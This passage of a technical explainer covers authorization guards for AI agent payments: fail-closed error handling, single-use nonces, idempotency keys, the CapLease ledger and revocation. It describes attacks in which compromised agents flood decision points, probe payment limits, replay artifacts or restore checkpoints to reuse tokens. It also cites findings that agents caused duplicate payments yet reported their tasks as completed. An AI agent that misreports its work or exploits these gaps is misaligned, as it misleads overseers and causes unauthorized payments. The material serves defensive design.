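A company could instead leave the parent's budget unchanged and deduct each child's payment from it as the payment happens. The total would stay within $1,000, but the parent might spend the child's $300 before the child could use it, and every guard would have to check the parent's balance before paying.

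OxDeAI's overview doesn't state whether creating a DelegationV1 reduces the parent's budget, and Nelson's receipt has no standard field for a budget. A company that uses either for payments needs to add budget accounting itself and keep a single record of balances for the parent and all its children.

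## What happens when a check cannot be completed

A guard may be unable to complete a check, for example because the decision point is offline, its reply breaks off halfway, or the guard is unable to determine the current time. A fail-closed guard treats each of these cases like an explicit `deny`.

If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the results of the checks, the rule is

run the payment only if *r*₁ = *r*₂ = ... = *r*ₙ = success.

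Fail-open guards often follow the reverse rule, which refuses the payment if some *r*ᵢ is `deny` and otherwise runs it. The two rules give different answers only when a result is missing, garbled or new, so ordinary tests, in which everything works, don't reveal which rule a programmer has written.

### Eight faults

| Fault | Fail-open mistake | Fail-closed response |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point unreachable | Treat silence as the absence of an objection | Refuse, and report a temporary fault |
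| Timeout | Pay when the waiting time runs out | Refuse, and don't act on an answer that arrives later |
| Malformed reply | Use the fields that survived and fill in the rest with defaults | Reject the whole reply and refuse |
| Unknown verdict or obligation | Treat anything other than `deny` as an allow, or skip the obligation | Refuse until someone updates the guard |
| Unreadable policy | Start with an empty policy, or skip the broken rule | Refuse to start, or refuse every action the policy governs |
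| Consumption store unavailable | Pay now and record the use later | Refuse, because the artifact may already be used |
| Stale revocation data | Assume that nobody has revoked anything since the last update | Refuse once the data is older than a fixed limit |
| Uncertain clock | Skip the expiry check, or trust a time supplied with the request | Refuse until the clock is reliable again |

*An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from June, allows exactly three verdicts: `allow`, `allow_with_signoff` (wait for a person's signed approval) and `deny`. The enforcement point must withhold the action if the decision point is unreachable, returns an error or times out. It must do the same for an unknown verdict, a missing or malformed field, a mismatched action hash or a receipt that fails verification. A final clause extends this rule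 to any state that the enforcement point can't match to a defined outcome, which would include an unreliable clock. Nobody has independently audited the profile.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* applies the same rule to the parts of an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls. If the policy file doesn't parse at startup, the gateway doesn't start. If a database query fails, the gateway returns a server error. The agent's client library treats any reply other than a success code as a denial. If the gateway's queue of security events is full, it also refuses actions that are high-risk or that change something, because it might not be able to record them.

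The guide states that a test backs each row of its fault table, but it lists no tests for a database error, an unparseable policy or a full queue. Code that handles these faults rarely runs in normal use, so a fail-open mistake there can go unnoticed for a long time.

A policy that breaks during an update is harder to handle than one that breaks at startup, because the guard still has the previous version in memory. Using that version keeps payments running, but if the update was meant to remove a supplier from the approved list, the guard will keep allowing payments to that supplier. A company that wants this fallback should limit it to a few minutes and alert someone immediately.

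### An error handler that lets payments through

Programmers usually create a fail-open guard by accident:

```python
def may_pay(action):
    try:
        reply = ask_decision_point(action, timeout_seconds=2)
        if reply.verdict == "deny":
            return False
    except Exception as error:
        log(error)
    return True
```

If the decision point is offline, `ask_decision_point` raises an exception. The handler logs it, and the function continues to its last line, which allows the payment. The programmer may have added the handler to stop the guard from crashing, but without the handler, the crash would have prevented the payment.

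The default branch contains a second mistake. A verdict of `escalate`, an empty verdict or `DENY` in capitals isn't equal to `deny`, so each of them also leads to `return True`. The corrected version reverses the default:

```python
def may_pay(action):
    try:
        reply = ask_decision_point(action, timeout_seconds=2)
        if (reply.verdict == "allow"
                and reply.action_hash == hash_of(action)
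                and can_meet(reply.obligations)):
            return True
    except Exception as error:
        log(error)
    return False
```

Now only one line allows the payment, and a reviewer can see every condition that leads to it. If `log` fails because the disk is full, the function raises an exception and returns nothing, so the calling code must pay only if the function returns `True`.

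Fixing one function doesn't protect others. AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026), which records the project's decision to fail closed, warns that every new type of resource or level of trust brings new unknown states. Developers have to check each one against the rule separately.

### The choice as a setting in Kubernetes and Envoy

Two widely used systems let administrators choose what happens when a check cannot be completed. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, can have a separate service, called an admission webhook, approve a change to the cluster before accepting it. Envoy, a proxy that passes network requests between services, can check each request with an external authorization service.

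| | Kubernetes admission webhooks | Envoy external authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `failurePolicy` | `failure_mode_allow` |
| Fail closed | `Fail` (default) | `false` (default) |
| Fail open | `Ignore` | `true` |
| Default waiting time | 10 seconds | 200 milliseconds, for services that use the gRPC protocol |

The Kubernetes values come from Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, which gives the permitted range for the waiting time as 1 to 30 seconds. Envoy's waiting time comes from *External Authorization*, which explains how to configure the filter, and the default for `failure_mode_allow` comes from an Envoy architecture overview with the same title. Both systems therefore fail closed unless an administrator changes the setting.

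Kubernetes and Envoy also keep statistics that separate faults from denials. The Kubernetes counter of rejected requests has a label for the cause, and Envoy counts the requests that it let through after an error because `failure_mode_allow` was `true`. A company that lets its checks fail open should watch the Envoy count, since those requests went through without a completed check.

Envoy's setting also applies when the authorization service is reachable but reports an internal error, according to Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*. If Envoy fails closed in that case, it returns status code 403 by default, the same code it uses for a denial, so the client can't tell from the code alone whether retrying might help.

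A 2024 flaw in Envoy shows the danger of failing open. According to *CVE-2024-23324* in the US National Vulnerability Database, clients could make Envoy send invalid requests to the authorization service and, if `failure_mode_allow` was set to `true`, get past the check. GitHub's security advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-gq3v-vvhj-96j6*, links it to connections that use the PROXY protocol, which can pass a client's original address from one proxy to the next. An attacker only had to make the check fail for their own request, not take the authorization service down for everyone.

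### What each choice costs

A system that fails open allows unchecked actions during every outage, and an attacker can cause an outage or wait for one. For this reason, AegisAgent rejects the option of letting actions through and raising an alert, which for a payment would arrive after the money had left.

If the company's system fails closed, the same attacker can't steal anything this way but can stop all payments by overloading the decision point. An agent compromised by prompt injection could do this from inside by sending thousands of proposals. Limiting requests per agent reduces that risk but doesn't stop an attacker who floods the network.

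Failing closed also has a cost when nobody is attacking. Suppose the decision point and the payment service are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A payment needs both, so the probability that it can go through at a random moment is

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, or about 99.8%.

In a year of 8,760 hours, the payment service alone would be down for about 8.8 hours, and the two services in series for about 17.5. If the guard also needs a separate consumption store with the same reliability, the total downtime rises to about 26 hours.

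A fail-open guard would keep the interruption at 8.8 hours but let payments through unchecked for nearly another 8.8 hours. An attacker who can cause outages could lengthen the unchecked period and choose when it happens. Supplier invoices can usually wait a few hours, so failing closed is the better choice for them.

The choice is harder when refusing an action does harm. An agent that monitors a company's systems may need to disable a stolen password or cancel a fraudulent transfer, and each minute of delay helps the thief. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a similar problem. When machines fail, Kubernetes marks the programs on them as not ready so that traffic goes elsewhere. These updates can trigger a webhook that checks them, and if the webhook is overloaded and times out, the traffic moves more slowly and the outage lasts longer.

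In the worst case, the system can't recover by itself. *Failing closed*, a page from the open-source policy project Open Policy Agent, describes a cluster that has to add a machine before its webhook can run. Adding a machine requires the webhook's approval, so neither can happen first. An administrator can resolve this by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't submit changes to that configuration to webhooks. The recovery may fail, however, if other software automatically recreates the configuration.

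For these reasons, a company should decide for each class of action whether an incomplete check blocks the action (failing closed) or lets it proceed (failing open). Kubernetes (2022) suggests failing closed for critical controls and allowing less critical ones to fail open. Schrock is stricter, holding that his profile should not be used for any class of action where availability matters more than safety.

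AegisAgent makes exceptions only for low-risk reads. Even those need care, because a read can load customer records into the context of an agent that an attacker controls. The exception also depends on tools being labeled correctly, as the CapLease tests with mislabeled tools showed.

A component can safely fail open if a later check covers the same risk. Kubernetes recommends this for webhooks that modify requests, as long as a validating check examines the final result. In the invoice system, a component that adds a department code to the payment memo could fail open because the guard would still compare the final payment with the approved one. The guard would refuse a payment missing the code only if the approval required it.

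### Redundant decision points

The most direct way to reduce refusals is to run a second decision point. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the year, or about 32 seconds. In practice, copies often share a network, a database or a faulty policy update. If just a tenth of each copy's downtime has a shared cause, the joint downtime rises to about 53 minutes. That is still a large improvement on 8.8 hours.

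The guard may query the second copy if the first doesn't respond, but not if the first denies the payment. Otherwise, an attacker could get a payment approved by whichever copy still had an outdated policy. The copies must also share one budget, as AADP requires, so the record of that budget can become a new single point of failure.

### Envelopes for small, routine actions

A company can also approve some actions before an outage. In Goujon's AAM/5C reference model, an enforcement point admits an act only if the act carries a verified token for that act or a verified "capability envelope". Goujon presents the model as a concept and reports no measurements.

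An envelope for the invoice agent might allow one guard to pay the electricity company up to $200 at a time and $600 in total before Friday. The decision point signs the envelope and sets aside the $600 while everything is working. During an outage, the guard can then make payments without contacting the decision point. It checks the signature, recipient, amount and deadline, and deducts each payment from the $600 in its own durable record.

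An envelope fixes the maximum loss in advance. An attacker who causes an outage can make the agent pay only the electricity company, and at most $600. If five guards each hold such an envelope, the limit is $3,000, so the decision point has to set aside the full amount for each. The guards also won't learn of policy changes during the outage. Envelopes therefore suit small, recurring payments, but not a $500 payment to a supplier that changed its account yesterday.

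### Emergency access

For urgent actions that don't fit an envelope, a company can provide emergency access, often called "break glass". In one Kubernetes example, users with a special `breakglass` permission skip a particular webhook. This is quick, but the permission covers every request that the webhook would have checked, and anyone who takes over such a user's account gets the same permission.

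A signed approval for one action is narrower. Two managers could use keys already registered with the guard to sign the exact payment, the guard's name, a nonce and an expiry time 15 minutes away. The guard would accept these signatures in place of the decision point's artifact and record their use locally.

This procedure deliberately relaxes the rule that a human approval is evidence and not an authorization. Nobody checks the budget or the current policy, so the company should allow it only for a short list of actions and review every use. The approval should also replace only a missing answer, not a `deny`. Schrock treats `deny` as final for that attempt and gives a person no way to approve the action anyway.

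An emergency procedure gives attackers another target. An attacker could overload the decision point and then send the managers an urgent request to pay a fake supplier by hand. The managers therefore need to verify the payment through a channel that the agent doesn't control, even under time pressure.

### Shadow mode before enforcement

Many unnecessary refusals come from mistakes that a trial would reveal, such as a missing supplier or too short a timeout. Shadow mode, like the dry-run mode of Google's judge, records verdicts on real actions without blocking any. Schrock calls this `observe` mode. The response gives `observe` as the effective decision and keeps the real verdict in a separate field, `observed_decision`, so a recorded denial never turns into an allow. A separate `warn` mode returns the verdict as advice that the caller may ignore.

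If the log shows that the guard would have refused 40 of 10,000 legitimate payments, 30 of them because of timeouts, the company can fix the timeouts before it turns on enforcement. Until then, the guard does not protect the company. Schrock forbids presenting an enforcement point in this mode as enforcing anything, because an operator could otherwise use the log as proof that every payment passed a check.

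Kubernetes recommends a different kind of trial for new webhooks that modify requests. Administrators first set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` and limit the webhook to a test area of the cluster. With this setting, requests proceed if the webhook fails, but its explicit refusals still take effect. Limiting the webhook to a test area keeps it from blocking requests elsewhere in the cluster if it refuses too much.

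### What an agent does after a refusal

A refusal stops an action, but the agent usually continues with its task. It may try again, look for another way or give up. Xu and colleagues tested how the form of the refusal affects what the agent does next, using 100 tasks in which the agent was under attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan.

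The improvement is large, although 45 tasks still weren't completed safely. In a separate set of 35 tasks, no form of refusal led to an unsafe effect, and all 97 benign cases succeeded. In these tests, which the system's own designers ran, clearer refusals made the agent more useful without weakening the guard.

At a minimum, an agent needs to know whether retrying could help. The same request may succeed in a minute if the decision point is offline, but repeating it only adds load if the policy forbids the payment. Schrock recommends that the stated reasons distinguish these cases, even though the guard withholds the action in both.

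More detail can also help an attacker who controls the agent. An attacker who sees the reply "5,000 exceeds the limit of 1,000" can request $1,000 next. The limit still holds, but the attacker needs only two attempts to steal the most it allows. A reply that revocation data is out of date also reveals that part of the system is failing.

The guard can instead give the agent a general code, such as `amount_not_permitted`, and write the exact limit to a log that only the company's staff can read. AegisAgent handles database errors similarly, keeping the error text on the server. A general code slows an attacker down but doesn't keep the limit secret, because an attacker could find a limit between $0 and $5,000 to the nearest dollar with at most 13 yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time. But a series of refused payments with changing amounts is easy to spot, and the company can freeze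 the agent after the first few.

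## Using an authorization only once

The guard recognizes a copy of the artifact for the $500 payment by checking the artifact's nonce against a consumption store, a durable list of nonces from used artifacts.

### Recording a nonce in one step

The obvious procedure is to look up the nonce, refuse the payment if the store contains it, and otherwise write it down and pay. This fails when an attacker sends two copies at the same moment:

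| Time | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guard looks up the nonce and finds nothing | |
| 1 ms | | Guard looks up the nonce and finds nothing |
| 2 ms | Guard writes the nonce | |
| 3 ms | | Guard writes the nonce |
| 4 ms | Guard pays $500 | Guard pays $500 |

oid4pay's *Authorization code single-use and cascade revoke (RFC 9700 §2.3)* describes the same race for authorization codes, which an application exchanges for an OAuth token. Two requests can both pass the check before either of them deletes the code.

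As with the daily budget, the remedy is to make the lookup and the write one atomic step. If the table has a uniqueness rule on the signing key and the nonce, the guard can send this command:

```sql
INSERT INTO used_artifacts (key_id, nonce, keep_until)
VALUES ('decision-key-7', '7b1e60d2...', '2026-10-07T12:01:02Z')
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

The database returns the number of rows it added. If it added one, this is the first use and the guard continues; if it added none, another request has already used the authorization and the guard refuses. AttestoPhoenix, an Elixir library, uses the same kind of insert to recognize repeated DPoP proofs across several servers. Another option is compare-and-swap, which changes a value only if it still has the expected old value. For example, if two requests try to change "unused" to "used" at the same time, only one can succeed.

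All guards that may accept an artifact have to share one store. BNB Chain's payment software documentation, *replay store*, warns that if each server kept the record in its own memory, every server could settle the same payment once. A record in memory also disappears when the server restarts. Attesto, a library related to AttestoPhoenix, won't start on a cluster of servers until the operator confirms that the servers share a store. Schrock's draft on approvals requires an online store with atomic updates at the executor.

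A company can instead keep a list of artifacts that nobody has used yet. oid4pay stores each new authorization code for 60 seconds, and a single database command reads and deletes the code when someone redeems it. oid4pay refuses a second request because the code is no longer in the database.

If a guard loses its list of used nonces, it would accept replays, because every unexpired artifact would look new. Storing a list of unused codes instead makes the system fail closed after such a loss, since every code then looks invalid, but the issuer has to write to the guard's store each time it issues a code.

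### How long to keep a nonce

The guard must keep a nonce for as long as it would otherwise accept the artifact. Clocks rarely agree exactly, so guards usually tolerate a small difference. If an artifact expires at 12:01:00 and the guard allows two seconds of tolerance, deleting the nonce at 12:01:00 would let an attacker replay the artifact until 12:01:02. After that, the expiry check rejects the artifact, and the guard can safely delete the nonce.

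An artifact with a 60-second lifetime therefore needs a record for up to 62 seconds. At 100 requests per second, the store holds

100 × 62 = 6,200 nonces.

At 200 bytes each, the stored nonces take up about 1.2 megabytes. If artifacts were valid for a day, the store would need to hold about 8.6 million of them, which is one reason to keep lifetimes short.

A fixed-size store can still fill up during an attack. Many caches make room by deleting the oldest entry, but here that would allow replays. An attacker who controls the agent could use the artifact for the $500 payment, then request and use thousands of artifacts for trivial actions. Once the store had deleted the payment's nonce, the attacker could use the $500 artifact again. A full store must therefore refuse new actions until old nonces expire. The attacker can then block legitimate payments for a while but can't repeat one. Separate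 limits for each agent keep one compromised agent from blocking the others.

The sample configuration of OxDeAI's early package keeps nonces for 3,600 seconds, with at most 256 per agent. It also allows 100 actions a minute, so an agent working at that rate would reach the nonce limit in about two and a half minutes. The package's README doesn't specify whether the software then refuses new actions or deletes old nonces, so a company using it would need to test this.

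Restoring the store from a backup has the same effect as evicting recent nonces, so the guard should then reject every artifact issued before the restore. With a 60-second lifetime, this blocks few legitimate payments, and the agent can request new artifacts for them.

### A crash between the record and the payment

Recording the use before paying risks leaving the invoice unpaid after a crash, while paying first risks a second payment. Engineers call the first order at-most-once execution and the second at-least-once execution. Neither guarantees exactly one payment, because the guard's database and the payment service are separate systems that can't both change in one indivisible step.

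After a restart, the guard may find an artifact marked as used but no recorded result. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have paid but its reply was lost. If it did pay, marking the artifact as unused again would cause a second payment. BNB Chain's software avoids one form of this mistake by never releasing the reservation once the blockchain has recorded a payment, even if the software's own store then reports an error.

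An idempotency key resolves the uncertainty. It is a stable identifier that the guard sends with the payment request and that the payment service stores with the result. If the guard is unsure what happened, it sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already paid, it returns the original result without paying again, but if it never received the first request, it pays now. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payment company, rejects a repeated key if the payment details have changed.

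The guard has to write the key to durable storage before it sends the first request, or it won't have the key after a crash. The payment service also has to keep the key for as long as the guard might retry. If the service deletes keys after a day, a guard that comes back online after two days must not retry automatically.

### Why checking first is not enough

If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the guard could check whether the payment exists and resend the payment only if it finds no record of it. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, proves in a preprint that no policy based only on such checks is always safe.

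Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀. In the first case, the network lost the request and the payment will never happen. In the second, the request is still on its way and the service will pay at *t*₀ + *δ*. New payments appear in the service's list after a delay of *λ*. A guard that always completes the payment in the first case must resend it by some time *t*₀ + *T*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the guard will have observed the same things in both cases by then, so it will also resend the payment in the second case, and the supplier will receive $1,000.

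If there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit, the guard can avoid this problem by waiting that long plus *λ* before it checks. Li tested this with simulated services. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave exactly one execution in 99% of cases. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour gave exactly one execution in only 84% of cases.

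In Li's main experiments, nine recent language models carried out tasks such as billing customers and posting announcements. Li introduced faults and counted the actual effects in a ledger that the models couldn't see. For four of the models, from four companies, Li also compared services that mostly lacked idempotency keys with services that accepted a key for every write. The table gives the share of cases in which an action happened more often than it should have:

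| Fault | Few services accept keys | All writes accept keys | All writes accept keys, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but its reply gets lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The service acts but returns an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The service acts after the agent has stopped waiting | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| The service completes half of a batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The network delivers one request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

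Better models help with only some of these faults. Across the six strongest models in the study, a lost reply led to a duplicate in 0.5% of cases, because the models usually checked before trying again. The same models duplicated 56% of late actions and 74% of actions that the network delivered twice. When the network delivers an action twice, the agent sees an ordinary success, so nothing prompts it to check.

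A key prevents duplicate actions only if every retry reuses it unchanged. Of 432 retries of late actions that reused the original key, none caused a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when the agent had sent no key at first or changed it for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`. The guard, not the model, should therefore create the key. The guard should also turn off automatic retries in its network software unless they include the key. In Li's tests, hidden retries without that safeguard reduced the share of tasks executed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

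These figures come from simulated services with injected faults, so they don't measure how often real payments go wrong. But in 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a company can't rely on an agent to report the problem.

### One approval, two artifacts

The choice of key matters because the guard may receive two different artifacts for one approval. A manager approves the $500 payment, and the decision point issues an artifact with nonce *z*₁. The guard pays, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent. The agent requests the payment again, and the decision point issues a new artifact with nonce *z*₂. The guard has never recorded *z*₂, so it pays another $500. If the guard derives the idempotency key from the nonce, the payment service receives two different keys and can't detect the duplicate either.

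This is semantic replay, even though no one presented an old artifact and the guard used each artifact only once. *Evidence Challenge* (2026), another Internet-Draft, states that each of its nonces applies to one attempt to present evidence and does not reserve the action itself.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) demonstrates a similar failure when an agent restarts from a saved state. An agent transferred $500 through a simulated bank that recognized duplicates by a reference number the agent generated. The researchers then restored the agent to a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent had no memory of the payment and repeated it with a new reference number, so the bank accepted the second payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. An attacker who runs a service the agent calls could trigger the restore by sending a malformed reply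 that crashes the agent. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) independently reports a double payment under one approval after a rollback.

Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to a state from before it had used a single-use approval token, so that it held the token again. A server that checked only the signature accepted the token again in both attempts, while a server that kept its own record of used tokens rejected it. The trials are few, but they show why that record must be kept outside the state that an operator restores with the agent.

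### A user's signature for each grant

One way to make a second artifact harder to obtain is to require a person's signature for it. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a protocol that does this and also keeps the service's API key away from the agent. A separate component, the custodian, stores the API key in encrypted form. The $500 payment would take these steps:

1. The agent proposes the operation *o*, which includes an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may perform it.
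2. The custodian creates a random token *r*, valid for a few minutes, and adds it to a list of unused tokens.
3. The user's device displays *o*. If the user approves, a passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where ‖ means joining values together and the label states the purpose of the signature. In the same step, the passkey produces material for a key *W*. The user's device sends *o*, *r*, the signature and *W* to the custodian as a grant.
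4. The custodian removes *r* from the list, checks the expiry time and the other fields, recomputes β and verifies the signature.
5. The custodian uses *W* to unlock the API key, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

A stolen copy of the custodian's storage isn't enough to recover the API key, because it doesn't contain *W*. An intruder who can read the custodian's memory during a payment can still take the key, so Yu and colleagues suggest special hardware to protect it.

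The custodian removes *r* even if a later check fails. This differs from the order described earlier, in which the guard consumes an artifact only after all comparisons. Someone who learned *r* could therefore invalidate the user's approval by sending a defective grant. The user would have to sign again, but no money would move.

For a payment, the user would normally permit one use. For harmless repeated actions, such as reading an inbox, the user can sign a standing grant with no limit on uses before it expires. The custodian enforces whichever limit the user signed, as long as nobody tampers with its record of tokens and grants.

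SUDP doesn't by itself link two grants for the same invoice. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent asks again, the user sees a correct description of the payment and may sign again because the first attempt appears to have failed. The supplier then receives $1,000 under two valid signatures.

### CapLease: counting uses of an approval

CapLease, the layer that Xu and colleagues place after the authority check, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of each artifact. It identifies the authorization as

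*α* = (*σ*, *e*ᵤ, *b*).

Here *σ* is the action identity described earlier, which consists of the principal, operation, arguments and resource. The confirmation event *e*ᵤ is the authenticated record of one decision by the user, and *b* is the number of times the action may happen. The nonce of an individual artifact isn't part of *α*.

For each authorization, a ledger stores a record with an identifier *ν*, a validity period and the execution context, which includes the executor and the session. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of *σ* and *e*ᵤ. A record contains *b* slots, one for each permitted execution, and each slot moves through three states:

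Issued → Prepared → Committed

For the $500 payment, *b* is 1 and the protocol works as follows:

1. **Issue.** The issuer computes *σ* from the complete arguments and checks that *e*ᵤ covers this action, principal and budget. In one transaction, it creates the record or retrieves the existing one. It returns an authenticated description of the record, called a manifest.
2. **Prepare.** The executor checks the manifest against the payment and the current policy version. A compare-and-swap then changes the slot from issued to prepared, so only one of several simultaneous attempts can succeed. The ledger assigns the idempotency key *k* = H(*ν* ‖ *j* ‖ tool), where *j* is the number of the slot.
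3. **Execute.** The executor sends the payment with *k*.
4. **Commit.** The payment service returns a receipt that contains *k*. The ledger checks it and marks the slot as committed.

If the agent asks again after a lost acknowledgement, the issuer finds the existing record for the same *σ* and *e*ᵤ. It creates no new slot. The state of the old slot determines what happens next:

| State after a crash | What may have happened | What the system does |
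|---|---|---|
| Issued | The payment has not started | Prepare the slot and pay |
| Prepared | The payment may or may not have happened | Send the same request again with the same *k* |
| Committed | The payment happened | Start nothing |

The slot number distinguishes permitted repetitions. If a manager approves two identical payments, *b* is 2 and each slot gets its own key, so the payment service doesn't treat the second payment as a retry of the first. The record identifier and slot number don't change after a restart, so the system always computes the same key for the same execution.

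A company may later owe the supplier another $500 under identical terms. A new confirmation creates a new *e*ᵤ and allows the new payment. The system should therefore look for an existing record before asking the manager to confirm a payment again. Otherwise, as with SUDP, a confused manager could create a second authorization.

Payments that run without a person's approval need another stable event in place of *e*ᵤ. The arrival of a particular invoice could be that event if the system assigns the invoice one identifier and reuses it when someone sends the invoice again. The protection would fail if the system created a new identifier for every request from the agent.

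### Three limits and the argument for them

Xu and colleagues count three things for each authorization: the slots that the issuer makes available, the slots that the ledger admits for execution, and the effects that occur in the outside system. They require

*N*(issue) ≤ *b*, *N*(admit) ≤ *b* and *N*(effect) ≤ *b*.

The argument follows the steps of the protocol. Only one record can exist for an action and its confirmation, and that record has at most *b* slots. Each slot can change from issued to prepared only once, so the number of admissions can't exceed the number of slots. Every retry of a prepared slot uses the same *k*, and a payment service that honors the key pays at most once for it. Together, these steps give

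*N*(effect) ≤ *N*(admit) ≤ *N*(issue) ≤ *b*.

The first two limits don't depend on the payment service, but the limit on effects does. If the service ignores *k*, the ledger can still show a single admitted payment while the supplier receives two. The argument also depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The canonical form separates different actions | One approval covers a payment to another account |
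| Each user decision has one stable identifier | One click creates two authorizations |
| Updates to the ledger are atomic | Two executors prepare the same slot |
| The ledger is durable and nobody can restore an older state | A used authorization becomes available again |
| Principals and manifests are authentic | Another executor uses the authorization, or someone raises its budget |
| The tool's trusted description is correct | A payment tool labeled as read-only avoids the check |

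The concern about older states is realistic. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore from a snapshot. In CapLease, the payment service might still detect the repetition if the restored ledger contains the original record, because the key *k* would be the same. If the backup is older than the record, the issuer could create a new record with a different identifier, and the payment service would receive a different key. After a restore, a company should compare the ledger with the payment service's records before it lets agents pay again.

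If the canonical form gives two descriptions of the same payment different identities, CapLease must refuse the second or ask for another confirmation. If asked to confirm, a manager may approve the payment again without realizing it is the same one.

### How often agents ask again

To measure how often this situation arises, Xu and colleagues gave agents an uncertain result after a high-risk action and recorded what the agents did next. They used three model families, 282 actions, four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds:

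3 × 282 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 trajectories.

In 4,036 of them (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate depended strongly on what had gone wrong:

| Outcome after the first action | Share of trajectories with an equivalent new proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behavior isn't specific to one family. A system that tracked only the identifiers of used tokens issued a new token for each of these 4,036 proposals. CapLease blocked them all and still allowed every legitimate first action.

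The 39.8% comes from trajectories that all contained an uncertain outcome, so it doesn't measure how often agents pay twice in normal use. Asking again can be a reasonable response to an uncertain outcome. Li's much lower rate of duplicates after lost replies is compatible with this result, because Li counted completed actions, while Xu and colleagues counted new proposals, which a ledger can intercept before they cause harm. Li also told the agents to act exactly once and usually gave them a way to check.

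### CapLease compared with other controls

A second experiment put nine configurations through 282 matched workflows. Each workflow tested four failures: an unauthorized first action, a change to the arguments after approval, a new artifact for an approval that the agent had already used, and a second use of the same artifact.

Three of the systems focus on whether an action is authorized. Progent enforces privilege policies that developers write. PACT tracks where each argument came from and what authority that source has. AIRGuard, described earlier, checks authority at the moment of action. The table gives the share of workflows in which each failure occurred:

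| Configuration | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh artifact for a used approval | Same artifact used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit on uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
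| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server-side ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two partial configurations show that a company needs both kinds of control. A ledger alone can't establish whether the first payment was legitimate, and an authority check that keeps no record of past payments will approve the same legitimate payment every time. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard have 100% rates because they don't try to count uses. They leave that task to another component, so the result isn't a flaw in what they do.

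The result for SUDP needs a larger qualification, because Xu and colleagues assumed that the system could create a second grant from the user's original confirmation. The protocol that Yu and colleagues specify requires a new signature over a new token for every new grant, and the passkey has to verify the user each time, so the agent can't get a second grant unless the user approves the payment again. SUDP also permits software to sign on the user's behalf, and the test fits a deployment where that software treats an old confirmation as sufficient.

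### Crashes and the plain ledger

Xu and colleagues also stopped and restarted the processes at twelve points in the protocol, across 12,000 test schedules. When the receiving system honored the idempotency key, no used authorization became available again, and there were no excess admissions or duplicate effects. All prepared and committed operations remained recoverable. In 7,896 further tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses, none of the three limits failed. The legitimate cases used their full budgets, so the system didn't achieve these results by refusing everything.

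The researchers then repeated the crash test with a receiving system that ignored the key. This negative control produced duplicates when the process stopped after the effect occurred but before it received the receipt. The ledger had admitted only one execution, as designed. The test confirms that a company can't guarantee a single payment by improving only its own ledger.

The last row of the table is the most useful comparison for a company choosing a design. Xu and colleagues built a plain server-side ledger with the same records, uniqueness rules and transitions as CapLease. The executor received only an authenticated reference to the record, and the server checked each operation. This version prevented every failure that CapLease prevented. The signed manifest lets separate components inspect the scope of an authorization, but it adds no further protection against replay.

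A company with one central decision point can therefore enforce single use with an ordinary database, without adopting CapLease's format. This requires a uniqueness rule on the action and confirmation, an atomic change from issued to prepared, and an idempotency key that stays with the slot.

The evidence for the design is strongest where the design relies on well-understood database operations, and weaker on how secure it is in practice. It comes from one preprint by the people who built the system. Apart from the agent trajectories, the security tests mostly follow fixed scripts, so the zeros in the table show that the prototype behaved as designed in those scenarios. The scripts couldn't reveal attacks their writers hadn't thought of. The tests also depended on a trustworthy ledger and correct tool descriptions, both of which an attacker would have good reason to target.

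## Revocation and offline verification

At 12:00:20, twenty seconds after the decision point signed the artifact for the $500 payment, the supplier phones to say it never sent the invoice. The artifact is genuine, unused and valid for another 40 seconds. The guard cannot learn of the call from the artifact, so the company needs another way to withdraw the permission.

### Five ways to withdraw permission

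| Method | What it stops | What has to reach the guard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | One artifact, once its time runs out | Nothing | An agent that is delayed has to ask again |
| Revoking one artifact | That artifact | Its identifier | Someone has to know which artifact to revoke |
| Revoking a signing key | Everything the key has signed or will sign | The key's identifier | Legitimate artifacts from the same key also fail |
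| Raising an epoch | Every artifact with a lower number | One number | Agents have to request all their approvals again |
| Kill switch | Every governed action | One flag | All legitimate work stops |

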